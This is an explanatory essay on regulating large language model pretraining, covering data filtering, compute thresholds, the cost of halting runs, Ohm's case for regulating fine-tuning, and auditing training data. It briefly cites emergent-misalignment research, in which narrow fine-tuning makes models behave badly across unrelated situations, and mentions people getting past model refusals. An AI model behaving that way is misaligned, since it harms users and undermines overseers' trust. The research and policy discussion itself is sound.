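# Should regulators intervene in the pretraining of large language models?

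## What is decided during pretraining, and what could a regulator do about it?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of building one. The developer gathers a very large body of text, and a cluster of processors adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. Post-training covers all later training, such as teaching the model to answer questions and to decline some of them.

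Writers on AI regulation disagree over whether the state should have any say in pretraining. Ohm (2024), in *Focusing on Fine-Tuning*, argues that lawmakers should concentrate on the later stages, where changes cost less and can be targeted more precisely. Others argue that a developer's choices in pretraining determine much of what the model will be able to do, including dangerous things, and that those choices were made months before anyone tests the finished product. The answer depends largely on what the choices are and how hard they are to undo.

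### How developers make a language model

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed pattern of arithmetic that uses them. Given a stretch of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a chemistry textbook contains the words "sodium reacts violently with water", and the model is given the first four. If it gives "water" a probability of 0.25, the training software scores the error as the negative logarithm of 0.25, about 1.39. A probability of 0.5 would score 0.69. The software then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would have made "water" more probable, and shifts each one slightly in that direction. Over trillions of tokens, the average score, which engineers call the loss, goes down.

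A model learns some chemistry during pretraining, without anyone teaching it as a subject, because this helps it predict pages about chemistry. It learns French, programming and the biology of viruses in the same way, so one process produces both useful and dangerous capabilities.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. If you ask it a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions, as an exam paper would. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes such a model as rich in knowledge of language but not yet able to follow instructions or behave like an assistant. Post-training adds these abilities. Engineers show the model examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, in which they let the model attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust its parameters in favour of those that scored well. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds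 of post-training and did much of its safety work there. More recent recipes are more elaborate. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) used reinforcement learning to train five separate copies of their largest model, one for search, another for scientific reasoning and so on, then merged the copies into one.

The developer can place filters around the finished model. These are separate programs that check a user's request before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user. As Ohm points out, filters don't change the model's parameters, so a person with a copy of the model can run it without them. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer publishes.

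The line between pretraining and post-training has become less clear. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), frontier models now go through a "midtraining" stage between the two, on data closer to the tasks the developer cares about. Midtraining generally keeps the next-word objective, so it can reasonably be treated as the last part of pretraining, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) do in *Olmo 3* when they report how long their model took. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) also lists instruction-style examples, which are typical of post-training, among its pretraining data. This makes rules harder to draft, because a duty covering "pretraining data" applies to more or less material depending on what a developer calls by that name. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what developers publish, handles this by asking developers to describe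 every stage and letting them use their own terms, as its guidance in *What Carries Forward?* (2026) shows.

### Choices about data

A developer first chooses sources, such as web pages, books, code, scientific papers, and text in other languages. For each source, it also has to decide how to handle licences. It can pay for text, use only text that its owners have released for reuse, or copy text from the open web and risk lawsuits.

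Developers then filter the data, removing chosen kinds of material before training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI filtered text for its 2020 model GPT-3, aiming for quality and variety. It started with 45 terabytes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and kept 570 gigabytes, roughly one part in eighty. The Llama Team also filtered for other reasons, removing sites that held a lot of personal information, contained adult content or were ranked as harmful under Meta's safety standards.

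Training doesn't draw evenly on the remaining pool of text. The developer sets a mixture, meaning the share of training that each kind of text receives, and decides how often to repeat each source. Llama 3's mixture was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in languages other than English. GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web text, so a given Wikipedia article carried nearly eight times the weight of a given web page. An inspector with only a list of sources would miss all this. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives a fuller account, with a table that lists the number of tokens, the number of passes and the resulting share for each source, and includes the sources that the team considered and left out.

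A growing part of the data is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote it. The K2 Team used about 10 trillion such tokens. An inspector tracing where that text came from would also have to examine the models that produced it.

Developers settle most of these matters before the run, through small-scale experiments. The Llama Team trained several small models on each candidate mixture and used the results to predict how a large model would perform on it. Developers can also change the remaining data during the run. The Llama Team raised the share of mathematics and non-English text, added more recent web pages and cut back sources that had turned out to be poor.

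Removing the effects of data is difficult once a model has trained on it. Brown and colleagues had meant to remove from GPT-3's training text any passages that overlapped with the tests they would use to score it, but a bug caused the filter to fail on long documents such as books. By the time they found out, retraining would have cost too much, so they kept the model and dropped several of the affected tests from the paper. That bug did nothing dangerous, but a developer who finds a manual for nerve agents in the data would face the same choice. To remove the manual's influence completely, the developer must retrain from a copy of the model saved before it trained on that material. If the material was spread evenly through the data, that means starting again from the untrained model. It is cheaper to train the resulting behaviour away afterwards, but the behaviour may return.

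### Choices about compute

The developer must also decide how large the model will be, how many tokens to train it on, and which machines to use for how long. Again, the developer starts with small experiments. The Llama Team ran a series of them, the largest at less than a thousandth of the final scale, and fitted a curve that pointed to a model of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. They then pretrained a model of 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

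Of these choices, model size is the hardest to change later, because a different size generally requires a new run. Developers can change the number of tokens during a run. A.X K2's developers planned about 8 trillion tokens for the first stage and stopped at 6.4 trillion. A developer who sees that the loss is still falling can also train for longer than planned.

Pretraining takes up most of the time spent training a model. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, using up to 1,024 processors, and about 9 days on post-training. They estimated the total cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per processor-hour. Meta used up to 16,000 processors for Llama 3, and the Llama Team counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, most of them caused by faulty hardware. The machines still did useful work more than 90 per cent of the time, because the software regularly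 saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and resumes from there after an interruption.

A regulator that stopped a training run would destroy little work. The stop would cost $768,000 a day for 16,000 idle processors at $2 an hour each, plus whatever the developer lost by being late.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, a single FLOP being one operation on decimal numbers, and estimate it with a rule of thumb:

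training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) sets out that working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or four.

For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10^23 because they use 174.6 billion parameters. For a hypothetical newer model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The closest real model, Llama 3, took 3.8 × 10^25.

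Discussions of AI regulation often cite two compute thresholds above which legal duties apply: 10^25 FLOP, from the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP, from a 2023 US executive order that a later administration rescinded. GPT-3's training compute is far below both. The invented model's is 3.6 times the European threshold and about a third of the American one.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10^25 | Relative to 10^26 |
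|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Invented model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| K2-Horizon flagship, active parameters | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| K2-Horizon flagship, all parameters | 376 billion | 15.1 trillion | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.4 | 0.34 |

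The invented model takes 114 times as much compute to train as GPT-3 but has only a little more than twice as many parameters. The rest of the increase comes from training on more tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that a developer with a fixed compute budget can trade parameters against tokens. In an extreme case, Qwen3-1.7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but took more compute to train.

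The last two rows of the table describe the same model. The K2-Horizon flagship is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), which applies the rule of thumb to a range of open models, counts only the active parameters for such models. This is correct because idle parameters take part in almost no arithmetic. But using total instead of active parameters raises the compute estimate by a factor of sixteen, enough to move it from below 10^25 to above it, so a law based on "parameters" would have a large loophole if it didn't specify total or active.

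Otherwise the rule is rough but usable. A fuller count for Meta's Llama 2 models in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) was 12 to 20 per cent higher than the rule's estimate. An error of that size would raise the figure for the invented model to 4.3 × 10^25 at most, which would not move it across the European threshold. But it would put a run estimated at 9 × 10^24 just over that threshold.

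Regulators would also have to decide whether to count post-training towards a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would leave it out, partly because it usually took around 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case that they knew of. The share may no longer be so small, since post-training took nine days out of 56 for Olmo 3, though days on a cluster don't measure the number of operations.

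### Five degrees of intervention

Suppose a company called Tarn plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters. A regulator could intervene to varying degrees.

The lightest measure is a disclosure duty, which lets Tarn train on any data it likes but requires it to publish a table of its data sources when it releases the model. The table must give the number of tokens from each source and the number of passes over them.

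The notification requirement applies to the training run, before a model exists. Thirty days before the run starts, Tarn must send the regulator its compute estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the location of the machines and the planned dates. Tarn can estimate the compute because it knows the model size and token budget in advance. The regulator has no right to block the run, but it gains time to ask questions and arrange tests.

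Rules on data content go further, since they restrict what Tarn may do. One such rule might forbid training on laboratory protocols for making certain viruses more contagious, and require Tarn to screen all 15 trillion tokens and log what it removes. Before training starts, Tarn can fix a faulty screen and repeat the screening. If an inspector discovers 10 trillion tokens into training that the screen missed a whole archive, Tarn faces the same problem OpenAI did with its bug, but has already used more than seventy times as much compute as OpenAI had.

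Under prior approval, also known as a licence to train, Tarn may not begin training until the regulator has approved its security and testing plans. The approval might cover up to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model of this size on about 16.7 trillion tokens. Tarn has to ask again to go beyond that.

Finally, the regulator might have the power to halt a run in progress. Suppose Tarn has trained on 9 trillion tokens when tests of a checkpoint show that the model can help a novice plan an attack on a water utility, and the regulator orders a stop. Stopping the processors is easy, but the order would achieve little unless it also covered the checkpoint. The checkpoint is already a working model, trained with about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Tarn could post-train and sell it, or somebody could steal it.

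This ranking from light to heavy is only approximate. An approval that arrives within two days burdens Tarn less than a content rule that excludes a third of the web from the training data. The measures also depend on one another, since a regulator can hardly halt a run it doesn't know about.

### Governing pretraining, or only counting it

All five measures apply to pretraining itself, because each imposes a duty concerning Tarn's data or its training run. Compute thresholds are often used instead to identify which companies will owe a duty later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and places whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. For example, a rule might require anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP to test whether it can help with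 cyberattacks before releasing it. Tarn falls under that rule because of its pretraining compute and must test its model some months later, but the rule does not affect what data Tarn uses or when it starts the cluster.

Such rules can be split into a trigger (who is covered) and a duty (what they must do). Either part can involve pretraining without the other, as in these invented examples.

| | The duty concerns pretraining | The duty comes later |
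|---|---|---|
| **The trigger is training compute** | Above 10^26 FLOP, obtain permission before starting the run | Above 10^25 FLOP, test the model before release |
| **The trigger is something else** | Anyone selling a model to hospitals must keep patient records out of its training data | Any chatbot with ten million users must have an incident hotline |

People who argue about "regulating pretraining" often have different cells of this table in mind. The objection that compute is a poor guide to danger counts against the top row, but not against the hospital rule. The objection that faults are cheaper to fix after pretraining counts against the left-hand column. A regulator could accept that second objection in full, follow Ohm in focusing on later stages, and still use training compute to decide which developers to focus on. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly for this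 purpose, as a first filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention. They don't think compute alone should generally determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

The two parts do constrain each other through timing. Bommasani and colleagues observe that quantities become measurable at different times: a developer can estimate compute before training, but gets test results only once there is a model and knows the number of users only after release. A duty about training data therefore needs a trigger that the developer can foresee when choosing the data. Compute usually qualifies, but not always. Suppose a duty to filter begins at 10^25 FLOP, and Tarn had planned a shorter run of 4 trillion tokens, at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, to stay under that threshold. The loss is still falling at the end, so Tarn continues to 5 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The duty now applies, but only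 after about 4.2 trillion unfiltered tokens have gone into the model. A drafter could avoid this by tying the duty to planned compute plus a margin, so that a developer who plans to finish just below the threshold has to filter from the start.

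## What is the case for leaving pretraining to developers?

Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, writes for lawmakers and judges who want a company to change its model's behavior, for instance by making the model less racist or stopping it from defaming someone. He advises them to intervene in post-training, all of which he calls fine-tuning. He concludes that "law and policy may be relatively hands-off" with pretraining.

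Ohm supports this conclusion with five premises. He states nearly all of them in terms of what a model writes for its users, and his running example is politeness. The premises are less relevant to harms that can occur before a model has any users, such as theft of the model during training.

### Later training needs fewer examples

A developer who wants a polite model could try to remove the rudeness from billions of pages before pretraining. Or it could pretrain on everything, then show the model a few thousand labeled examples each of polite and impolite text. Ohm thinks a few hundred of each might be enough, and he cites a project that steered a model with 80 handwritten questions and answers. So little data can work because the model already represents language in detail and has only one new thing to learn. At OpenAI's prices in early 2024, anyone could train GPT-3.5 on 10,000 sentences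 of 100 tokens each for $8.

Post-training still takes much less compute than pretraining, but good data for it can be expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning as traditionally the most labour-intensive step. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), a team of lawyers and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions to train CoCounsel, an AI legal assistant. According to Ohm, OpenAI spent millions of dollars and many months training GPT-4 not to produce outputs such as racist speech and instructions for bioweapons. That is far less than the $100 million or more that pretraining GPT-4 reportedly cost.

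How easily a developer can correct a model matters less if the correction doesn't last. If a few hundred more examples could bring the unwanted behaviour back, someone could undo the developer's work as easily as the developer did it, and this premise would lose most of its force for open-weight models. Ohm expects a milder problem, in which developers endlessly fix behaviours and users find ways around the fixes.

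Corrections also don't help until the developer has made them. During the months OpenAI spent correcting GPT-4, it held a base model that would write instructions for bioweapons. Anyone who stole the model at the start of that period would have had a version without any of the corrections.

### Unwanted text is hard to find in a huge corpus

Ohm thinks that a developer who searches billions of documents for impolite or racist ones will miss many of them and throw out many harmless ones. His example is C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", which Google built from the same web archive that OpenAI used for GPT-3. To make the text less likely to produce an offensive model, Google deleted every page containing any entry on a list of "bad" words. Shutterstock, a stock photo company, had started the list to keep offensive suggestions out of its website's autocomplete, and by the time Ohm wrote,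 the list had more than 400 English entries. Since these included phrases such as "gay sex", Google removed a disproportionate number of pages on LGBTQ topics. Ohm calls the result the worst of both worlds, because the model may still be offensive and has also lost useful material.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured the word list's effect by building C4 with and without it. The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8 per cent, but the deleted documents held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens, or 21 per cent. They averaged about 1,400 tokens each, against about 430 for those kept, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Only 31 per cent of a sample of the excluded documents were largely sexual. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed,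 and the list also removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English.

This is good evidence against word lists but weaker evidence against data filtering in general, because a classifier (a separate model trained to sort documents) can often tell a page of medical advice from pornography, which a word list can't do. Even a good classifier makes many mistakes when the unwanted material is rare. Suppose that one page in 10,000 describes how to make a virus more contagious, and that a classifier is right 99 per cent of the time about harmful and harmless pages alike. Out of a billion pages, it finds 99,000 of the 100,000 harmful ones but also discards about 10 million harmless ones.

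Whether that is acceptable depends on the goal. A developer trying to keep out virology protocols might accept losing 1 per cent of its data, and would worry more about the 1,000 pages that got through. Politeness is a harder case because rudeness is common and comes in degrees, and a useful model has to recognise it. So this premise is more convincing for qualities spread through all writing than for a narrow subject found in relatively few sources. For a narrow subject, it would fail if developers could show that a filter leaves a model unable to help with that subject but about as good at everything else. Experiments on data filtering test whether filters can do this.

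### A failed run is too expensive to repeat

Ohm writes that the main pretraining run can take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If a developer tries to make the model polite during that run and fails, it can't afford to start again and has to fix the problem in post-training anyway. In post-training, the developer can change something, test the model, and try again.

This is a strong argument against ordering a company to repeat pretraining because of a fault found later. It is much weaker against a rule that applies before the run, when the developer would pay to screen the data but not for a second run. The expense of retraining could even be a reason to check earlier. For example, checking the output of GPT-3's faulty data filter before training would have cost OpenAI far less than retraining.

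Ohm's premise would also weaken if small trial runs could show whether a measure will work at full scale. The Llama Team used small models to choose a mixture of data, but they were predicting general performance. Predicting whether a large model will be polite, or will lack a dangerous capability, may be harder, because a small model may not be capable enough for the difference to appear. Developers can also improve a measure that failed in one model when they train its successor, since, as Ohm observes, companies replace their base models with new versions and seldom retrain old ones. Finally, not every run costs $100 million, and some developers could afford to repeat one that costs $2.75 million, as Olmo 3's did.

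### "Be fair" gives an engineer little to act on

Ohm expects legislators to require that models be "fair", "unbiased" or "truthful". An engineer can't work out from the word "fair" which sources of web text to use. Ohm compares such requirements with the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which requires "data protection by design and by default" but gives designers only broad principles, such as using no more personal data than necessary. He thinks law is better suited to post-training, where developers already adjust a model's behaviour and can do so repeatedly.

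But "fair" is no more precise in post-training. The difference is that engineers get feedback sooner. In post-training, they can show the model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, see whether it ranks them differently, and train it again. In pretraining, they don't see most of the effects of a choice until months later.

Legislators can also write more specific rules. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, generally oppose duties on the pretrained model but make an exception for discrimination, which they think developers must tackle at its source. They would have developers audit their training data for misrepresentation of protected groups and add synthetic text to correct it. For example, software could copy passages about nurses and doctors and swap the male and female names. Ohm leans the other way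 on bias, though he doesn't consider the question settled. An engineer would know how to carry out the audit and correction that Hacker and his colleagues propose, whatever the effect on the finished model. A duty to report a model's training compute is even clearer and needs no definition of fairness.

So law can give specific instructions about pretraining. Ohm's premise is more defensible as the claim that legislators seldom know which instruction would produce the behaviour they want. To refute that claim, someone would have to show that a particular rule about data reliably changes the finished model as intended.

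### Later changes are narrower

Ohm compares the two stages to a funnel. A change at the wide end, in pretraining, affects everything the model does. At the narrow end, a judge can stop a model from defaming one person with less risk of altering anything else. He thinks this should appeal particularly to judges, who try to avoid effects beyond the case before them.

He also admits that post-training has side effects that nobody can yet predict or easily measure. Training a model to stop defaming someone might make it worse at some kinds of mathematics, better at translating French, or slightly more racist. Later research has made this concession more important. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes changes made after pretraining as often "highly variable and unpredictable". It cites work on "emergent misalignment",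 in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Researchers were still testing defences in 2026. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments with two rounds of fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 and two open models.

Training a model to be polite is quite different from what these experimenters did, so their results don't show that ordinary corrections go wrong in the same way. But they do show that a small training set can change a model's behaviour broadly. This creates a tension within Ohm's argument, because a judge can't assume that a few hundred examples will have only a narrow effect.

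The side effects of post-training don't by themselves defeat the premise, because data filtering also has side effects, as the filtering of C4 showed. A useful test would be to pursue the same goal with both methods and compare how much each damages the model's other abilities. Ohm cites studies on bias with conflicting results.

### What Ohm would still settle in pretraining

Ohm makes an exception for goals that are fundamental to the model. He mentions reports that the Chinese government had criticised Chinese companies' models for a pro-Western and pro-democracy slant. If the slant exists and comes from the large amount of English text written in the West, he thinks it may be best to fix it in pretraining, by raising the share of Chinese text. Goals such as not copying a particular artist's style are far too narrow for pretraining.

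Dangerous capabilities are hard to place on this scale. Ohm lists bioweapon instructions, along with racist speech and conspiracy theories, among the outputs that OpenAI tried to suppress in post-training. However, *Controllable AI* (2026) says that models acquire their general capabilities in pretraining, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that fine-tuning usually doesn't raise general capability significantly. If a model's competence in biology comes mainly from pretraining, it is closer to the fundamental end of Ohm's scale than his list suggests. Post-training can teach the model to decline certain questions, but someone who gets past the refusal may still be able to use that competence.

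He makes a second exception for claims that the training itself was unlawful, such as suits by copyright owners or by people whose personal data a developer used without permission. Changing what the model writes can't resolve these claims, because the alleged wrong is that the developer copied the text, which happened before anyone used the model.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Ohm would have the law focus on a later stage of training, but other writers would have it focus on the hospital, bank or employer that uses a model. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) gives the reason that harm often arises when people interact with AI rather than during training. The paper treats national security as an exception.

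Hacker and colleagues developed the argument in response to a draft of the EU's AI Act. The draft would have imposed the full set of high-risk duties on any general-purpose model that somebody might use for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants. Because a language model can do almost anything with text, its developer would have had to analyse the dangers of every such use, including many that nobody would ever attempt. Hacker and colleagues would impose the duties only when a company actually uses the model for a high-risk purpose. They compare this to the rules for screws, which a manufacturer must make to aerospace standards if they go into a spaceship, but not if they are sold in a DIY shop.

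Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, compares models to computers and pens, whose makers don't have to guarantee that nobody will misuse them. He would hold the person who misuses a model liable and require safety checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. However, he accepts that the law could make developers publish how they built their models and data sets, much as food companies print nutrition labels.

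Wang and colleagues give the fullest recent version of the case. A model that writes children's stories may also draft contracts and check computer code. These uses raise quite different concerns and have little in common beyond the model's technical features, such as its size and training compute. Regulators who write rules for the model itself must therefore rely mostly on those features, and their rules end up broad but shallow. Companies can also evade technical definitions. EU law on genetically modified crops covers plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. A rule about pretraining data could have a similar result. If Tarn is barred from pretraining on an archive of virology protocols, it might train on the archive a month later and call that fine-tuning.

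From the New World's *Towards a Sane Compromise on AI*, an undated series of advocacy articles, makes a case close to Ohm's. It proposes applying all rules on content at a single point, the end of fine-tuning.

Regulating uses is difficult in practice mainly because the companies using a model often lack the necessary information. A small company that adapts a model for hiring can't document training data it has never seen. Hacker and colleagues would therefore compel developers to share information with the companies that use their models, and let courts protect trade secrets. Even a use-based system would then have some influence over pretraining, since a developer can share only the records it has kept.

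Wang and colleagues would allow technical rules only if laws about uses and consequences are impractical for the risk in question, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. They discuss AI-assisted biological weapons as a possible case, but note that an attacker also needs materials and a laboratory, and that governments can screen orders and license researchers. How far a regulator can rely on use-based rules therefore depends partly on whether those physical barriers would still stop an attacker with a capable model's help.

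### When regulating results is not enough

Regulators had to choose between regulating a process and regulating its results long before language models existed. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes between rules that apply to a firm's results, its methods and its planning. For example, a regulator can limit pollution, require a particular filter on the chimney, or require the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them.

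Meat and poultry processing is an example of the planning approach. American inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require processors to identify each point in production where they could control contamination, set a limit at each point, monitor it and keep records. The firms choose the limits and methods. They don't need approval in advance, but inspectors may read their plans and records and take their own samples.

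Coglianese and Lazer argue that regulating results works when the government can measure them at reasonable cost, and that prescribing methods works when firms are alike and their technology is stable. When neither condition holds, they see a strong case for requiring firms to make plans. Developers pretrain their models in different ways and change their methods with each model, so the conditions for prescribing methods aren't met. Whether regulators can measure results at reasonable cost depends on the harm. Anyone can check whether a chatbot still defames a certain person, so a regulator can judge the result and ignore how the developer achieved it, much as Ohm recommends. Measuring whether a model would help one user in ten million to cause an epidemic is far harder. Wang and colleagues doubt that tests of a general-purpose model are good evidence of its effects in actual use.

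For harms of that sort, a planning duty could cover pretraining without the regulator choosing any data. Tarn would have to write down which parts of its data might teach a dangerous capability, how it will screen them, when it will test checkpoints, and what it will do if a test goes badly. This would also answer Ohm's objection about vague commands, because Tarn's own engineers would supply the detail. The weakness is enforcement. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms are unlikely to carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public unless the regulation makes them. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, for example, required firms to write plans but not to follow them. A regulator of pretraining would need some way to verify that the developer had followed its plan.

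Howard relies mainly on liability, which makes people pay after they have done harm. Coglianese and Lazer, citing the legal economist Steven Shavell, note that liability alone is sometimes too weak to make firms take enough care, especially over problems such as pollution. One reason, which applies directly to AI, is that a firm can't lose more than it is worth. For the owners of a $10 billion developer, a disaster costing $500 billion would be no worse than one costing $10 billion. Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used. Someone defamed by a chatbot usually faces neither problem, so the argument for acting before the harm is much stronger for catastrophes than for the cases Ohm mostly discusses.

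### Harm before release

Howard maintains that a model can't cause harm until somebody uses it, so developing one can't be a harmful activity. His argument depends largely on what counts as use. A company's employees may work with a model for months before the public sees it, and engineers may connect it to other computers while they test it. A law on uses could cover both activities if it defined "use" broadly enough, but not if it applied only once a product reached its first customer. Serious damage caused by a model during training or testing would refute Howard's claim, unless he counted those as uses.

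Theft is a bigger problem for Howard's argument. He writes that people will obtain powerful models through blackmail, bribery or theft, so attempts to control their spread are futile. But a thief won't obey a law on uses either, and may have a base model with no post-training or filters. The danger then depends on what the model learned in pretraining and how well the developer guarded it.

A regulator could address the second of these alone, by setting security standards for the machines and leaving the data to the developer. The possibility of harm before release is a good reason for the state to take an interest in training runs while they are under way, but it is a reason to regulate data only if filtering would make a stolen model substantially less dangerous.

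### Competition

Ohm warns that a hands-off policy may entrench the largest technology companies, because only they can afford to pretrain the largest models. They also control what smaller firms can do in post-training. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* describes fine-tuning as feasible for most firms, but a firm first needs access to a pretrained model. The model's owner decides whether to grant that access, and can charge for the fine-tuning and then for each use of the fine-tuned model.

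Hacker and colleagues fear that regulation would entrench rich firms such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. They argued that only such firms could afford to comply with the draft AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, and that many small and open-source developers would have to give up. Howard worries most about licensing, because a new company would need permission to build a model as good as those of the leading companies, and those companies might come to influence the licensing board. From the New World argues that one advantage of intervening at the fine-tuning stage is that companies face the costs later in their development.

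Both fears can be justified, because they concern different costs. The price of computing already keeps most firms out of large-scale pretraining, and a hands-off policy does not lower it. A new legal duty adds a compliance cost, which is proportionally larger for a small developer. If compliance cost $1 million per model, it would add 36 per cent to the cost of Olmo 3 and at most 1 per cent to that of GPT-4.

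A regulator can address market power and compliance costs separately. In *Polyphonic AI Regulation*, Lim (2026) calls for antitrust scrutiny at each layer of the industry, from computing infrastructure to finished applications, and treats open-source competition as a counterweight to the dominant firms. That approach would address those firms' power directly, with or without rules on pretraining. A duty that applied only above a high compute threshold would spare most small developers the compliance costs. It would still affect a challenger whose training runs had grown large enough to compete with the leaders'. If such companies stopped just below the threshold to avoid the duty, Hacker and colleagues' fear would be justified.

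## Can an outsider check what data and compute went into a model?

A company that wants to avoid a compute threshold could stop its training run just below it, or finish the run and report a smaller number. One more argument for leaving pretraining alone is that the state shouldn't make rules it can't check, so it matters whether a regulator would notice. Suppose the law forbids training on a certain archive of virology protocols. Tarn, the invented company with the 400-billion-parameter model, pays to filter the archive out and signs a declaration that it has done so. A rival signs the same declaration but keeps the archive in. If nobody can tell which company complied, the rule has cost Tarn money without protecting anyone.

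This argument combines three problems. Developers disclose little about their data and compute, outsiders can learn little from a finished model about its training text, and the records a developer hands over may be false. A law can solve the first by requiring disclosure. The other two are technical, and how far engineers have solved them differs considerably between data and compute.

### What developers disclose

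*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company has published a particular piece of information. The average was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from a harder test, since the 2025 index kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged and made some others stricter. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the training compute of its 2024 model (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but gave no figure in 2025.

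Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what goes into building a model: 20 cover data, nine cover compute, and five cover training methods, cost and staff organisation. Companies did worst on these, averaging 9.2 out of 34. IBM raised that average by scoring all 34, while the other twelve companies averaged about seven. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored three at most, and Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. The only item that a large majority disclosed was the name of their compute provider. The indicators on data sources weren't especially demanding, since companies only had to disclose the five largest sources for each way of acquiring data, such as licensing it or generating it with another model.

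IBM's score shows that a company can answer these questions and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other companies and may have less to lose than a developer competing for the most capable model. Other developers have good reasons not to answer, because a list of sources helps competitors and anyone who wants to sue over copyright. Anthropic settled one copyright suit for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these topics. Some laws now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the developers write these summaries themselves.

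### Testing a finished model for a text

An outsider who distrusts that account might try to test the model itself. Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest version uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. Models tend to predict a text slightly better if they trained on it, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the data. But a low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict. A model can predict most of a standard software licence whether or not it trained on that copy. Better tests compare the model's loss with that of reference models, some of which trained without the text.

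In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tried several such tests on open models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The developers had published the training data, so the researchers could check every guess. In most settings the tests did barely better than chance. One cause is that pretraining uses an enormous amount of text and goes through most of it only once or a few times, so any single document has little effect on the model. Another is that it can be unclear whether a text counts as being in the data, since a news article that the developer never collected may share whole paragraphs with one that it did. The researchers also noted that some earlier successes came from comparing older texts in the training data with newer texts outside it, so those tests were probably detecting the difference in date.

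Hayes and colleagues tested in 2025 whether a stronger attack would do better. They trained many reference models of up to a billion parameters, which is too expensive for most outsiders. The attack worked, but its score stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. The score is the chance that the attack ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score below 0.7 might justify asking a developer some questions, but it wouldn't support a fine.

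The one good exception is when a model reproduces a long, unusual passage word for word, because the developer almost certainly trained it on that passage, directly or through a copy. But a model that doesn't reproduce the virology archive may still have been trained on it, so this test can't show that a developer left the archive out.

### Replaying parts of the run

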